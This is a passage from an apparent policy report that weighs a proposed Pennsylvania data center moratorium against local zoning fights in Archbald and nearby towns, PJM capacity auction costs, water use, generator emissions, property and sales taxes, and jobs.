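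The longest dispute on record was over the generators. Stop Archbald Data Centers paid $10,000 to Michael Cork, a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard who also runs a consulting firm. Cork estimated that pollution from the generators could cause $3 million to $124 million in health damages a year. Cornell paid $15,000 to Thomas Muscenti of Trinity Consultants. He testified for more than three hours at the August hearing, which WVIA's *Data center developer wants majority of Archbald council to recuse themselves* (2026) covered in detail. Muscenti argued that the project would need air permits from Pennsylvania's Department of Environmental Protection (DEP), and that the permitting process would protect people's health.

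Muscenti had not done his own analysis of the pollution. He criticized Cork for using COBRA, a federal model that estimates the health effects of changes in emissions, saying it was meant to evaluate clean energy policies. He ran the model for a housing estate heated with natural gas, to show that almost any development would produce a health cost in it. When council members asked him to run it for the 588 generators, he declined. A lawyer for the residents asked whether a truck that passes its emissions inspection could still harm someone who breathed its exhaust all day, and Muscenti accepted that a pass did not rule this out.

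The two experts answered different questions. Muscenti showed that Cornell could probably get a permit if it used generators that meet the strictest federal emissions standard, which its lawyer said it would do. Cork estimated how the exhaust might affect people, but the top of his range is about 40 times the bottom, so the figure depends heavily on which generators the developer installs and how it uses them. Gaughan, who attended the August hearing, wanted to hire Cork for the countywide study.

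At that hearing, Cornell also asked six of the seven council members, all but Altier, to step aside, saying that they were biased and that the company had a constitutional right to a fair hearing. The borough's solicitor, Jay O'Connor, disagreed and pointed to the eight hearings Cornell had already received. According to Bolus (2026), in *Archbald borough council decides against recusal*, the council refused the request on 9 September. It had 45 days to decide whether the project met the borough's zoning regulations.

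It voted 7-0 against the campus on 21 October, three days before the deadline. Altier's vote weakens the suggestion that only biased members opposed the project, but a court could still find that the others should not have taken part.

Cornell was soon preparing to sue, and by 30 October its lawyers at Reed Smith had written to tell Gaughan to preserve information about Wildcat Ridge (Bolus, *Data center developer plans litigation against Archbald*, 2026). Gaughan had no vote on the project, so the letter shows that even a commissioner who only speaks against a campus can become involved in the litigation. On 19 November the company appealed the borough council's zoning denial to Lackawanna County Court (Bolus, *Data center developer appeals Archbald Borough Council's decision to deny zoning*, 2026).

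To survive the appeal, the denial must rest on a specific zoning requirement that the application failed to meet, or on strong proof of harm. The nine hearings gave the council far more evidence to cite than it had for Project Scott. A recent state appellate ruling in a Northampton County case may also help. The court held that the developer of an industrial facility was not entitled to zoning approval without identifying a future tenant, according to Law360's *Pa. Landowner Not Entitled To Approval Of Factory On Spec*. Archbald could make a similar argument if Cornell still had no end user when the hearings closed, though the result would depend on how closely the two ordinances match.

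Developers remained interested in Archbald after the two denials. In mid-October, Corscale held an open house for Project Gravity and brought experts to answer residents' questions, according to *Archbald residents* (Bolus, 2026). The project's campus would displace the Valley View Estates trailer park. An earlier developer, Western Hospitality Partners, signed an agreement to buy the park in October 2024, more than a year before the borough had zoning for data centers.

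### Other towns, other outcomes

Olyphant's council took the opposite course from Archbald's. On 17 November it voted 5-2 to settle with the developer ERCOR Triboro LLC and accept a $101 million community benefits agreement, a contract in which a developer promises money or services to the community hosting its project. Residents had pleaded with the council to refuse (Bolus, *Olyphant Council sides with data center developer over pleas from residents*, 2026). The agreement left out the Mid Valley School District. Three days after the vote, Judge Terrence Nealon ordered the parties to clarify the settlement and asked the district to attend a hearing, so the terms may still change (Bolus, *Lackawanna County judge seeks clarification in settlement agreement*, 2026).

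Ransom Township's supervisors denied a data center application from Scranton Materials. One objection was that runoff from the site would flow down the mountain into Lindy Creek and could overwhelm $23 million of flood protection that the city of Scranton is installing. The company can return with a stronger application, according to Audacy's *Ransom Township supervisors deny Scranton Materials data center application*.

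A developer dropped its plans for Blakely in September 2025 after local protests, Hurdle (2025) reported, so the borough did not have to rule on them. That was five months before Gaughan asked for a pause. A withdrawal is probably the easiest outcome for a borough, since the council has no decision to defend.

### What a refusal costs

A borough that refuses a campus has to pay lawyers for the hearings and the appeal, and it may also need its own experts to answer the developer's. In Archbald, residents paid part of that cost by hiring Cork and a lawyer. Few small towns could count on as much help as Archbald had. Stop Archbald Data Centers had more than 12,000 members by the time Gaughan proposed his health study, which is more than the borough's population.

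The prospect of a lawsuit can decide how a local government votes on a data center. In December 2025 the council in Springdale, a borough near Pittsburgh, voted 5-2 to approve one at a former power station. Several members who voted yes had reservations but said that fighting the developer in court would be futile (Engel, 2025, *Springdale Council approves data center despite resident resistance*). Saline Township, Michigan, voted to block a data center, and the developer soon sued. The township settled, and its officials negotiated a few million dollars for emergency services, farmland preservation and other community investments (Spotlight PA, 2026).

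A council that refuses a data center also gives up whatever the developer might have paid. Olyphant's $101 million gives a rough idea of what a council in the county can get, though projects differ and the payments depend on the developer carrying out its plans. If Archbald loses in court, it could get the campus anyway and have less leverage to negotiate benefits. While it lasted, a moratorium would spare councils the cost of defending refusals, but it would also delay payments to towns that want a deal.

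### Several campuses at once

These cases weaken the claim that local governments are powerless without a moratorium. Archbald refused two very large campuses within seven months, and its hearings on Wildcat Ridge tested the developer's evidence in more detail than a statewide study probably would. But Archbald had unusually well-organized residents and mostly new council members, and either refusal could still be reversed. Springdale and Olyphant had the same basic zoning powers but made different choices from Archbald's.

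The hearings also could not establish the combined effect of several campuses. Cork's generator estimate covered only Wildcat Ridge. If all 51 buildings proposed in Archbald had as many generators each as the buildings at Wildcat Ridge, the borough would have more than 2,100. Nobody has shown that they would, and the real number would depend on the tenants and on how many campuses developers build, which a council hearing one application cannot reliably determine.

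State permits do not necessarily fill that gap. At the August hearing, Tamara Misewicz-Healey, a cofounder of Stop Archbald Data Centers, argued to Muscenti that issuing each polluter a permit had not guaranteed clean air overall, because Lackawanna County had failed to meet federal ozone standards for more than a decade while industry continued to operate there.

Data centers can also affect places outside the municipality that votes on them. Ransom Township's supervisors had to consider a flood risk in Scranton, and Olyphant's council approved a settlement that left out the school district. The effects of their electricity use spread most easily. One campus proposed in the area would use more power than the region's largest power plant can produce, according to Spotlight PA (2026).

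Gaughan's health study could have examined the air pollution in three to four months without a pause in approvals. It would not have covered water or electricity, and each council would still have had to apply its own ordinance to the project it was reviewing.

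## Testing the electricity argument for a pause

Commissioner Thom Welby's concern about power bills, which he raised in January, has a sound basis. Data centers, including many not yet built, have added billions of dollars to electricity costs across the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, and the supply of power plants has not kept up with demand. But Pennsylvania shares its grid, and much of that cost, with 12 other states and the District of Columbia, so a pause in one state would do less to hold down household bills than the size of the problem suggests.

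### How forecast demand becomes a charge on bills

PJM, which runs the shared grid, has to make sure there are enough power plants for the hottest and coldest days of the year. It pays plant owners to be available in a future year, on top of what they earn from selling electricity. PJM buys this availability, called capacity, at an auction, normally three years ahead. It forecasts the highest demand, adds a reserve, and accepts offers starting with the cheapest. Every plant in an area gets the same price, however low its offer. Electricity suppliers cover the cost and pass it on to their customers.

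A higher forecast can therefore raise the bills of people whose own electricity use has not changed. A data center pays for its own capacity, but if its demand pushes up the price, everybody else pays more for theirs. In July 2026, PJM bought 138,318 MW for the year that begins in June 2028 at $325 per megawatt per day, according to its *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). That comes to $16.4 billion over 365 days, and each extra $10 on the daily price would add about $505 million a year at the same volume. When PJM (2026) announced the result, it noted that customers will not pay exactly this total, because some suppliers own power plants or have contracts that fix their costs.

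The price was $28.92 for the year that began in June 2024. It jumped to $269.92 the following year and has been at least $325 in every auction since. A cap that PJM worked out with the region's governors and federal regulators has kept it from going higher. PJM estimates that without the cap, the July price would have been $554.72 in most of the region and the auction would have cost $13.3 billion more.

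Even so, PJM could not buy enough capacity. It wanted a reserve margin of 20% and got less than 15%, which left it 6,831 MW short. Only 525 MW of the capacity it bought came from new or expanded plants. PJM says it may still be able to meet demand in 2028, but with thinner reserves and more risk. In its report on the previous auction, PJM blamed a similar shortfall on surging data center demand and supply-chain problems.

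### The market monitor's 46%

Monitoring Analytics, an independent company, monitors PJM's markets. After the July auction, its president, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive that data centers were responsible for $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the charges from PJM's last four main capacity auctions. That implies a total of about $64 billion, which matches PJM's figures.

The monitor estimates how much data centers added to each auction's cost by calculating what the auction would have cost if PJM had left existing and projected data center demand out of its forecast, then subtracting that from the actual cost. For the December 2025 auction, Monitoring Analytics (2026) put the difference at $6.5 billion, which is 40% of the actual cost, or 65.5% of what the auction would have cost without data centers. News coverage uses both kinds of percentage, so it helps to check which one a report is using.

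The table sets the monitor's estimates, which RTO Insider and Utility Dive reported as they came out, beside PJM's prices and totals.

| Year covered (June to May) | Price per MW per day | Total cost | Due to data centers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | 63% |
| 2026–27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | 45% |
| 2027–28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 40% |
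| 2028–29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 38% |

Data centers' share has fallen because the cap has held the total near $16 billion while the estimated cost without data centers has risen from $5.4 billion to $10.1 billion. The decline therefore does not show that data centers matter less. But they are not the only reason costs are high, since even the $10.1 billion is well above the $2.2 billion cost of the 2024–25 auction. That auction covered a smaller area, though, and PJM has since changed how it measures what a power plant can contribute.

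About $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion attributed to data centers was for ones that developers had not yet built but might have running by 2027–28, Utility Dive reported. Over three auctions, forecast demand above the existing level cost $21.3 billion. The total cost of all three auctions was roughly $47 billion, which a headline from the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026) gives as the cost of unbuilt data centers alone.

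Capacity is also only one part of a power bill. In 2025, capacity made up about 16% of PJM's wholesale costs, electricity itself 60%, and transmission 22%, according to Utility Dive. The monitor found that data centers accounted for 9% of all wholesale costs in the first part of 2026 (Howland, 2026, *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*). Spread evenly over the roughly 67 million people in PJM's region, the $6.3 billion from the latest auction would be about $94 each for the year. Households use about 37% of the region's power, so the amount on their bills might be closer to $35 a person. Businesses would pay the rest and might pass some of it on in their prices.

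### Forecasts and duplicate requests

The auction charges customers for forecast demand, so an inflated forecast costs them money. In its 2025 forecast, PJM expected summer peak demand to grow by about 70 GW over 15 years, to 220 GW. Over 20 years, it expected growth of 2.0% a year, or about 75 GW by 2045. PJM's *2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026), published in January, raised the 20-year growth rate to 2.4%. It forecasts a peak of 222 GW by 2036, an increase of 65.7 GW in ten years, and an increase of 96.7 GW by 2046.

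However, PJM lowered its forecast for the next few years, cutting the figure for summer 2028 by 4.4 GW, partly because it had vetted planned data centers more strictly. Demand in the region is growing fastest in the territory of PPL Electric Utilities, which serves the Scranton area. According to Utility Dive, PJM expects peak demand there to rise by 6.4% a year, which would nearly double it in ten years.

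PJM's forecast starts from what utilities report about large customers who want power, so duplicate proposals can inflate the total. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which represents that state's utility customers, found that the utilities' requests implied about as much data center growth in PJM as outside analysts expected in the entire country. The requests for 2028 came to 32 GW, which would cost nearly $1 trillion to build at about $30 billion per gigawatt.

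Data center inquiries can far exceed the projects likely to be built. PPL reported 60 GW of data centers waiting to connect but only about 14 GW with advanced-stage agreements, according to Energy Central's *PPL Electric ‘advanced-stage’ data center pipeline grows 32%, to 14 GW*.

PJM adjusts the requests rather than simply adding them up. For the 2026 forecast, PJM (2025) labeled a project "firm" only if it had an electric service agreement or a construction commitment, and let only firm projects affect the capacity auction. It also assumed that a data center would take at least 36 months after opening to reach full demand. PJM's board has since ordered further work on duplicate requests, and PJM (2026) hired the consultancy Charles River Associates to make an independent data center forecast.

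The estimates were still shrinking in the autumn. PJM initially planned a one-time "backstop" purchase of 6,800 MW to cover its shortfall. Then utilities lowered their large-load forecasts, and analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said the purchase could be as small as 630 MW (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). A drop of more than 90% is strong evidence that the earlier forecasts were too high for the years that mattered, though the missing data centers may be late rather than canceled.

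Pennsylvania's consumer advocate and four others want PJM to fix this before it buys more capacity. On 27 November, they asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates PJM, to postpone the auction planned for 9 December. They also want a separate auction for data centers, according to Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026). The market monitor had also called for a delay, according to Howland's *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (2026). PJM objected that uncertainty about data centers is like the other forecasting uncertainties it handles, that the cap protects customers, and that leaving data centers out could mean buying too little capacity. The last objection has some merit, because the region would be short of power if the data centers were left out and then arrived. A separate auction would largely address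 it by buying capacity for the data centers at their own expense.

### One campus in households

Wildcat Ridge, the 1.6 GW campus that Archbald's council refused, would use 14 terawatt-hours of electricity a year at full power. That would supply 1.4 million households, assuming each uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year, roughly the U.S. average.

However, PJM (2024) estimated data centers' demand at 70% to 90% of the capacity they had requested. If the campus averaged 80% over the year, it would consume about 11.2 terawatt-hours, enough for 1.1 million households. At 70%, it would consume enough for just under a million households, which is still a very large new demand for one borough.

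### What a Pennsylvania pause would do to prices

In the July auction, the capacity price was the same everywhere in PJM, from Chicago to northern Virginia to Scranton. If a developer moved a campus from Archbald to Ohio, PJM would still need capacity for it, and Pennsylvanians would still pay the shared price. A pause could lower that price only to the extent that projects moved outside PJM, shrank, or never got built.

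PPL expected data center demand in its Pennsylvania territory to grow from 800 MW in 2026 to 14.4 GW in 2034. That increase equals about a fifth of the total demand growth PJM forecasts for its region by 2036. If much of PPL's increase disappeared, PJM's capacity price would probably fall eventually. But a three-year pause would give developers time to find sites in neighboring states that are also in PJM.

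The price cap makes a small reduction in demand less useful. Without the cap, the July price would have been far above $325, so demand in PJM would have had to fall a lot before the price dropped below that level. Taking 1.6 GW out of the forecast would have covered less than a quarter of the shortfall, which would have improved reserves but probably not lowered anyone's bill. The cap applies to four auctions, the last of which is planned for December. If the cap then lapses, a drop in demand could lower the price more.

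Households would also see almost no change in capacity charges while a three-year moratorium was in force. PJM has already set capacity prices through May 2029, and the December auction would set them through May 2030. If the General Assembly passed the moratorium in January 2027, it would expire before then. The projects it stopped would mostly have added to demand in the 2030s, because developers need time to build a campus and PJM assumes the campus then takes at least three more years to reach full demand.

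A pause might help sooner by removing speculative projects from utilities' forecasts. Some of those projects are duplicates, so removing them would not send real demand to another state. But PJM's auction forecast already excludes projects without firm commitments, and many campuses still waiting for zoning approval probably have none. PJM's board has also called for states to review large additions to the forecast. Pennsylvania could use such a review to challenge doubtful projects without stopping sound ones.

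The state cannot change the rules of the capacity auction. Monitoring Analytics (2026) notes that under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Hughes v. Talen Energy Marketing* (2016), federal rules for the capacity market override state actions that interfere with them. A state law setting a different capacity price for data centers would probably count as interference, but a pause on land-use approvals probably would not.

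### Local power lines and the model tariff

The case for a pause is stronger for transmission lines and substations. Much of the cost of local upgrades falls on the customers of the utility that builds them, so Pennsylvania could avoid some of it by acting alone. The main risk for households is that a utility builds for a campus that never opens or uses much less power than its developer promised, then recovers the money from its other customers. A moratorium would prevent new approvals from adding to that risk while it lasted.

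Federal regulators have not removed the risk. In July, consumer advocates from five states complained that a FERC order on large customers in PJM failed to address who pays for network upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). Because PJM plans some lines for the whole region, Pennsylvanians may also have to help pay for upgrades that serve data centers in another state, and a pause in Pennsylvania would not prevent that.

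The state can also protect customers from local costs by charging those costs to the data center. On 30 April 2026, the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (PUC), which regulates the state's electric utilities, voted 5-0 for a model tariff for large customers (*PUC Acts to Protect Ratepayers, Guide Data Center Growth*, 2026). A tariff sets the prices and conditions on which a utility serves its customers. The model is meant for customers that need 50 MW or more, or groups of nearby facilities that together need 100 MW. Wildcat Ridge would have needed 32 times the individual threshold.

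Under the central rule, a "but for" test, a new customer should pay for any upgrade the utility would not have needed without that customer, even if others also benefit, Utility Dive reported. The customer may build some of the upgrades itself. The commission also sought guidance on collateral, minimum contract terms and exit fees, which matter if a developer abandons a project. With enough collateral, the utility could recover its costs from the developer instead of raising other customers' rates.

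One of the main disputes was over how large a customer must be for the tariff to apply. According to the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission's *Interconnection and Tariffs for Large Load Customers* (2026), Senator Katie Muth, the sponsor of the moratorium bill, wanted the threshold to be 20 MW for larger utilities and 1 MW for smaller ones. The state's consumer advocate suggested 25 MW for the larger ones. PPL proposed 200 MW if the commission insisted on a threshold, arguing that a low one would cover factories and discourage investment. The commission kept 50 MW but said utilities could apply the tariff to smaller customers. It also decided that a data center cannot get under the threshold by building its own generators.

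The tariff has two serious weaknesses. It is only a guideline, so a utility can decline to adopt it or propose weaker terms, and it cannot change the regional capacity price. In *Pennsylvania regulators move to protect utility customers from data center costs*, the Environmental Defense Fund's Zimmerman (2026) praised the standard for new transmission lines but said many gaps remained. PJM depends on states to fill some of them. According to *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (Howland, 2026), PJM told FERC in August that the success of its backstop purchase depends on states protecting retail customers from cost shifts.

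For local transmission costs, a binding version of the tariff would do most of what a pause could, and it would keep working after three years. A pause would still be useful if utilities were about to commit to major upgrades before such rules took effect.

### The industry's answer on cost and reliability

On 4 March, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price increases caused by data centers' energy and infrastructure needs. Bowring says they cannot keep that promise under PJM's current rules, because the auction sets the same price for data centers and households. He wants data centers to contract for their own power plants, or else buy capacity through a separate auction under 15-year contracts.

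Environmental groups, consumer advocates and some state legislators urged PJM to require data centers to supply their own electricity or accept power cuts when supply is short. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group whose members include Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, opposed the requirement and backed a voluntary version, Canary Media reported. The market monitor called the voluntary approach unenforceable. Companies would have little reason to volunteer if they could get reliable power without paying for new plants.

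Another defense is that PJM has made the problem worse. *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reconstructs the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs. It estimates that errors in the model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027, and mainly blames PJM's auction design and modeling for higher bills. SemiAnalysis sells its energy research to clients, and its estimate depends on its own version of PJM's model.

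That estimate and the monitor's can both be right. Extra demand costs more when PJM counts too little supply, so the same dollars can appear in both calculations. If SemiAnalysis is right, correcting the model would lower bills in all 13 states without stopping any construction.

On reliability, PJM has proposed cutting power to some new large customers during a shortage before it takes steps that affect existing ones, according to Power Magazine. Governor Shapiro's August order also has rules on power supply and curtailment. A data center that can switch to batteries or generators for a few hours puts less strain on the grid when power is scarce. In Archbald, though, backup power could mean running hundreds of diesel generators near homes.

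## Testing the water, health and tax arguments for a pause

Moving a campus from Archbald to Ohio would affect Archbald's water supply, air and tax base but barely change Pennsylvanians' capacity charges. These local effects are therefore a better reason for a state pause than power bills, provided the evidence for them is sound. The evidence is fairly good on water and much weaker on health, and most of the figures for local revenue come from developers' promises.

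### Where 300,000 gallons a day comes from

WVIA's story on Gaughan's letter, citing the Environmental Law Institute, reported that a single data center uses an average of over 300,000 gallons of water a day for cooling, as much as 1,000 homes. However, that figure does not appear in *AI's Cooling Problem*, a 2025 post by the institute about data centers and water.

An August 2022 NPR story, WYSU's *Data centers, backbone of the digital economy, face water scarcity*, attributes the same number and the same comparison with 1,000 households to Arman Shehabi, a scientist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The story puts a mid-sized data center's consumption at around 300,000 gallons a day "all told," just after mentioning the water that power plants use, so it is unclear whether Shehabi meant only cooling at the site. EESI's *Data Centers and Water Consumption* gives nearly the same amount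 for cooling, 110 million gallons a year, but as the maximum for a medium-sized center.

The best measurements come from *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* (Cooley and Shimabuku, 2026), a brief from the Pacific Institute, which researches water policy. It compiles annual figures for 65 sites worldwide from Google, Microsoft and an academic paper. The median site withdrew 121,000 gallons a day. The mean was 436,000 because a few sites withdrew far more than the rest, and the range was 270 gallons to 3.9 million.

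Some of that water goes back to the river or sewer. The rest is consumed, mostly by evaporation, and nobody downstream can use it. The median site consumed about 88,000 gallons a day, and the mean was about 337,000. So 300,000 gallons is a reasonable average for big technology companies' sites, but it is more than three times what a typical site consumes.

The companies did not report each site's size or cooling method, and a "site" could be one building or a whole campus. For 29 of the 65 sites, Cooley and Shimabuku had to estimate consumption from withdrawals. Annual averages also don't show demand on the hottest days, when a data center can need 3 to 30 times its average, while a hospital's peak is usually no more than three times its average.

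Industry groups cite a 2024 study by Virginia's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission to argue that most data centers use no more water than a large office building. But 91% of the sites in the Pacific Institute's data withdrew more water than the average large office building, which used 18,000 gallons a day according to a 2012 federal survey. Both claims could be true, since the institute's sample consists mainly of big companies' sites, which are a better guide to the campuses planned in Lackawanna County.

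### Why water use varies so much

In evaporative cooling, water absorbs heat from the servers or the air around them, and some of it evaporates and carries the heat away. The salty water left behind needs treatment. A closed-loop system recirculates the same liquid past the servers. If fans cool that liquid with outside air, the site needs little water after the first fill. In Springdale, near Pittsburgh, the developer proposed a closed loop that would need an initial 500,000 gallons, according to TribLive.

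A data center with "closed-loop" cooling can still use a lot of water if the loop passes its heat to a cooling tower that evaporates water, so a council should ask where the heat finally goes. Dry cooling avoids evaporation but takes more electricity than evaporative cooling, which adds to demand on the grid. Kyle Myers, a vice president at the data center company CyrusOne, told NPR why operators often choose evaporation: "Water is super cheap."

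A data center's water use depends as much on its size as on its cooling. U.S. data centers consumed an average of about 0.36 liters of water per kilowatt-hour of computing in 2023, according to Cooley and Shimabuku. EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, estimates that a 150 MW center would consume 340,000 gallons a day at about that rate. But one estimate for AI data centers is 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour, and at that rate the same center would consume 1.7 million gallons a day.

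The Wildcat Ridge campus in Archbald, with a summer demand of more than 3.3 million gallons of water a day, would have used about 0.33 liters per kilowatt-hour at its full 1.6 GW. That rate is close to the national average, so the campus would have needed that much water mainly because of its size. WVIA reported that the developer's witnesses also discussed cooling the campus with mine water from under the borough, which could have spared some drinking water.

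Project Gravity, also in Archbald, would take up to 360,000 gallons a day from the Lake Scranton reservoir system, according to Audacy's *Scranton City Council to press water company over data center reservoir plan*. That is about 51,000 gallons per building across its seven buildings, compared with 236,000 per building at Wildcat Ridge. Different cooling systems, building sizes or power loads could explain the gap.

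### What the river basin commissions review

Most of Lackawanna County, including Archbald, drains into the Susquehanna River. A project in the river's basin needs approval from the Susquehanna River Basin Commission, a federal and interstate agency, if it consumes more than 20,000 gallons of water a day, averaged over 30 days. According to the commission's *Data Centers & Water Use*, the rule applies even if a data center buys all its water from a public utility. The median site in the Pacific Institute's data consumed more than four times the threshold.

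A data center that relies on public water can apply to the Susquehanna River Basin Commission for a kind of general permit, which the commission's executive director can normally issue without a hearing. Because of public interest, the director now requires a hearing for every data center that applies, according to the commission's *Public Hearing Requirement for Data Centers Seeking ABR(e) Approval*.

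By early 2026, the commission had permitted only one hyperscale site, Amazon's in Salem Township, Luzerne County. In March it raised the site's limit from 60,000 to 129,000 gallons a day. Amazon had first asked for 277,000, according to PA Environment Daily's *Susquehanna River Basin Commission Approves Water Withdrawal Requests* (2026).

The rules are looser in the Delaware basin, which covers eastern Pennsylvania, including the county's southeastern edge. The Delaware River Basin Commission generally reviews withdrawals of more than 100,000 gallons a day from rivers or wells. A data center that buys water from a utility needs no direct approval, according to the commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*. If Amazon's site were in that basin, the commission would not have reviewed its purchase of 129,000 gallons a day. By March 2026, the commission had counted 18 proposed data centers in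 its part of Pennsylvania and received no applications.

A bill that passed the state House would narrow this gap. Data centers planning to use more than 100,000 gallons a day would have to notify DEP before construction and show that they would not harm the water source or people nearby, according to Huangpu, in *What's next for data centers in Pa.?*

### Several campuses on one water supply

The Susquehanna commission reviews each application for potential harm to other water users, so it takes some account of existing demand. But its review of one campus may leave out nearby campuses that have not applied. Wildcat Ridge and Project Gravity alone would have needed about 3.7 million gallons on a summer day, and developers had proposed four more campuses in the borough. No public assessment covers all six together.

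Archbald's situation is common. Curtin (2026) wrote in *Data Center Resource Consumption, Policy Priorities, and Regulatory Intervention* that environmental impact assessments, where they exist at all, rarely count the cumulative effects of several data centers. The University of Illinois' *Data Center Expansion in Virginia* calls for cumulative assessments where data centers cluster.

Pipes and treatment plants can reach capacity before a river runs short. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han et al., 2026) describes a request for 6 million gallons a day of capacity for a data center in Newton County, Georgia, which could have used up the county's surplus. "We just don't have the water," said a representative of the water authority. In Scranton, Pennsylvania American Water and DEP have indicated that the reservoir can supply Project Gravity. City council members doubted that it could do so in a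 drought and wanted to meet with the company.

New power plants could add to the demand for water. Andrew Dehoff, who directs the Susquehanna commission, warned in *What About Water?* (2025) of a "potential double impact" from data centers and the plants that serve them. Developers have proposed two large power plants in Lackawanna County.

Four power plants in the Susquehanna basin also use dry cooling, which had saved more than 45 billion gallons of water by the end of 2024, according to Stacey Hanrahan (2025), a spokesperson for the commission. The commission encourages data centers to do the same.

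Estimates of this indirect water use range from 2.4 to 12 times what data centers consume on site. *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that a leading federal estimate is too high for most places because it includes hydropower, whose reservoirs lose a lot of water to evaporation. The criticism is relevant in Pennsylvania, which gets little of its power from dams. A pause there would not stop the state's power plants from using water to supply data centers in Virginia or Ohio, since all three states share a grid.

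### How the state permits generators and gas plants

DEP regulates diesel backup generators as sources of air pollution. A developer generally needs the agency's approval before installing them and an operating permit afterward, unless emissions are low enough for an exemption or a general permit. Federal rules let operators run each emergency engine for up to 100 hours a year for testing and maintenance, with no limit during a power failure.

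In most of Pennsylvania, a site that could emit 100 tons of nitrogen oxides a year counts as a major source and faces stricter requirements. A developer can stay below that threshold by installing cleaner engines or accepting a binding limit on how many hours they run. Even routine testing could be noticeable at a very large campus. If Wildcat Ridge had tested each of its 588 generators for half an hour a month, one at a time, testing would have averaged nearly ten hours a day.

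An on-site gas plant raises a different problem because it may run all year. Pennsylvania requires new sources to use the best available pollution controls, and a large plant also needs a federal review of its effect on air quality. Residents can comment before DEP decides. At an agency hearing in August, about a dozen people spoke against a data center planned for Nesquehoning, Carbon County, according to *DEP hears pushback to data center* (Gower, 2026).

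### Measured and modeled harm

Diesel exhaust is harmful, and long exposure to it can cause lung cancer. The amount that people near a data center breathe is much less certain, because its generators seldom run.

Northern Virginia, which has more than 300 data centers, offers the best evidence from operating sites. In *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), JLARC found that their generators produced about 4% or less of the region's nitrogen oxides and a far smaller share of its fine particles. This is reassuring about regional air quality, but an estimate of total emissions does not show what someone living beside a cluster of generators breathes on a testing day.

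*The Unpaid Toll* (Han and others, 2024) estimated that emissions from Virginia's data center generators cause $220 million to $300 million a year in health damage, mostly spread across a wide area. The estimate assumes that the generators emitted 10% of what their permits allowed and uses COBRA, the federal model that featured in Archbald's hearings. The figure comes from a model, not from patient examinations or air measurements outside homes, and it would change in proportion to the 10% assumption.

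Everything the Archbald council heard about Wildcat Ridge's exhaust was also a forecast, since the campus did not exist. The noise studies by the developer's expert and the borough's consultant were forecasts too, and the consultant warned of a significant increase in noise.

JLARC found that data centers were generally not loud enough to damage hearing, but that the constant sound bothered some people living nearby. A survey of neighbors, like the one Gaughan cited in March, can document that annoyance, but it cannot show that a data center made anyone ill. People with complaints may be more likely to answer, and the survey does not measure respondents' exposure.

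In September, the Lackawanna County commissioners hired EmPower to do the countywide assessment Gaughan had proposed. According to *Lackawanna County Commissioners hire firm to study environmental and health impacts* (Bolus, 2026), the firm has 90 days to study more than a dozen proposed campuses and power plants, so results are due around mid-December. They could give the county its first estimate of the combined pollution, but they will depend on a model and on guesses about which campuses developers will build.

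### Who would collect what

In Pennsylvania, the borough or township, the school district and the county each tax real estate, and the school district usually gets the largest share. The state collects sales tax and corporate income tax. Workers pay a local income tax, which goes mainly to the places where they live.

Local property taxes in Pennsylvania generally cover land and buildings but not the servers inside, which can cost more than the building. Counties in Virginia tax the servers too, and Loudoun County has raised a great deal of revenue that way. A Pennsylvania borough should therefore be wary of revenue forecasts based on Virginia. WVIA reported that the economic study for Wildcat Ridge relied on information from Virginia and on AI-generated content.

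If assessors had valued Wildcat Ridge's land and buildings at $1.05 billion, half the project's reported cost of $2.1 billion, each mill of property tax ($1 per $1,000 of assessed value) would have raised $1.05 million a year. If the borough, school district and county together charged 20 mills, they would have shared $21 million a year. Both the valuation and the 20 mills are assumptions, and the owner could appeal the assessment.

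A community benefits agreement can add to those taxes. Olyphant's council accepted $101 million from its developer, about $20,000 for each of its roughly 5,000 residents. If the developer paid it in equal amounts over 20 years, the borough would get about $5 million a year, worth about $63 million today at a 5% discount rate. A faster schedule would be worth more, and the borough could get much less if the developer never finished the campus. The agreement leaves out the school district, but the district could still collect property tax on the buildings.

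### The sales tax exemption

Pennsylvania normally charges 6% sales tax on computer equipment, but legislators exempted qualifying data centers in 2021. The Shapiro administration has estimated that the exemption could cost the state about $2 billion in revenue by mid-2031, according to WHYY's *Pa. data centers*. That is the tax on about $33 billion of equipment.

The real loss could be smaller, because some companies would have bought their equipment for sites in other states if Pennsylvania had taxed it. The Data Center Coalition says repeal would signal that Pennsylvania is "closed for business." It is hard to tell how many projects depend on the exemption, since companies have an incentive to say they need it.

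Legislators can end the tax exemption without a moratorium. Audacy reported on two bills, SB 1344 and HB 2532, that would repeal it. A pause would temporarily reduce the exemption's cost by delaying purchases, but the exemption would still be in place when the pause ended.

### Permanent jobs

JLARC found that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center employs about 50 people full time, around half of them contractors. Construction employs up to about 1,500 people at its peak, but only for a year or two. The industry flyer *America Needs Data Centers* (2026) claims "hundreds of full time jobs" at an operating data center, with average salaries above $100,000.

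The two figures are compatible if the flyer means a campus. At 50 jobs per building, Wildcat Ridge's 14 buildings would have employed 700 people on about 575 acres, a little over one per acre. If each worker earned $100,000 and paid a 1% local income tax, the towns and school districts where they lived would have received $700,000 a year. That is a small fraction of the possible property tax, so a council's financial case for a data center depends mostly on taxing the buildings. Gaughan was right that the industry employs relatively few people for the land it uses, but 700 well-paid jobs would still matter in a borough of 7,500.

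### An impact fee like the one on gas wells

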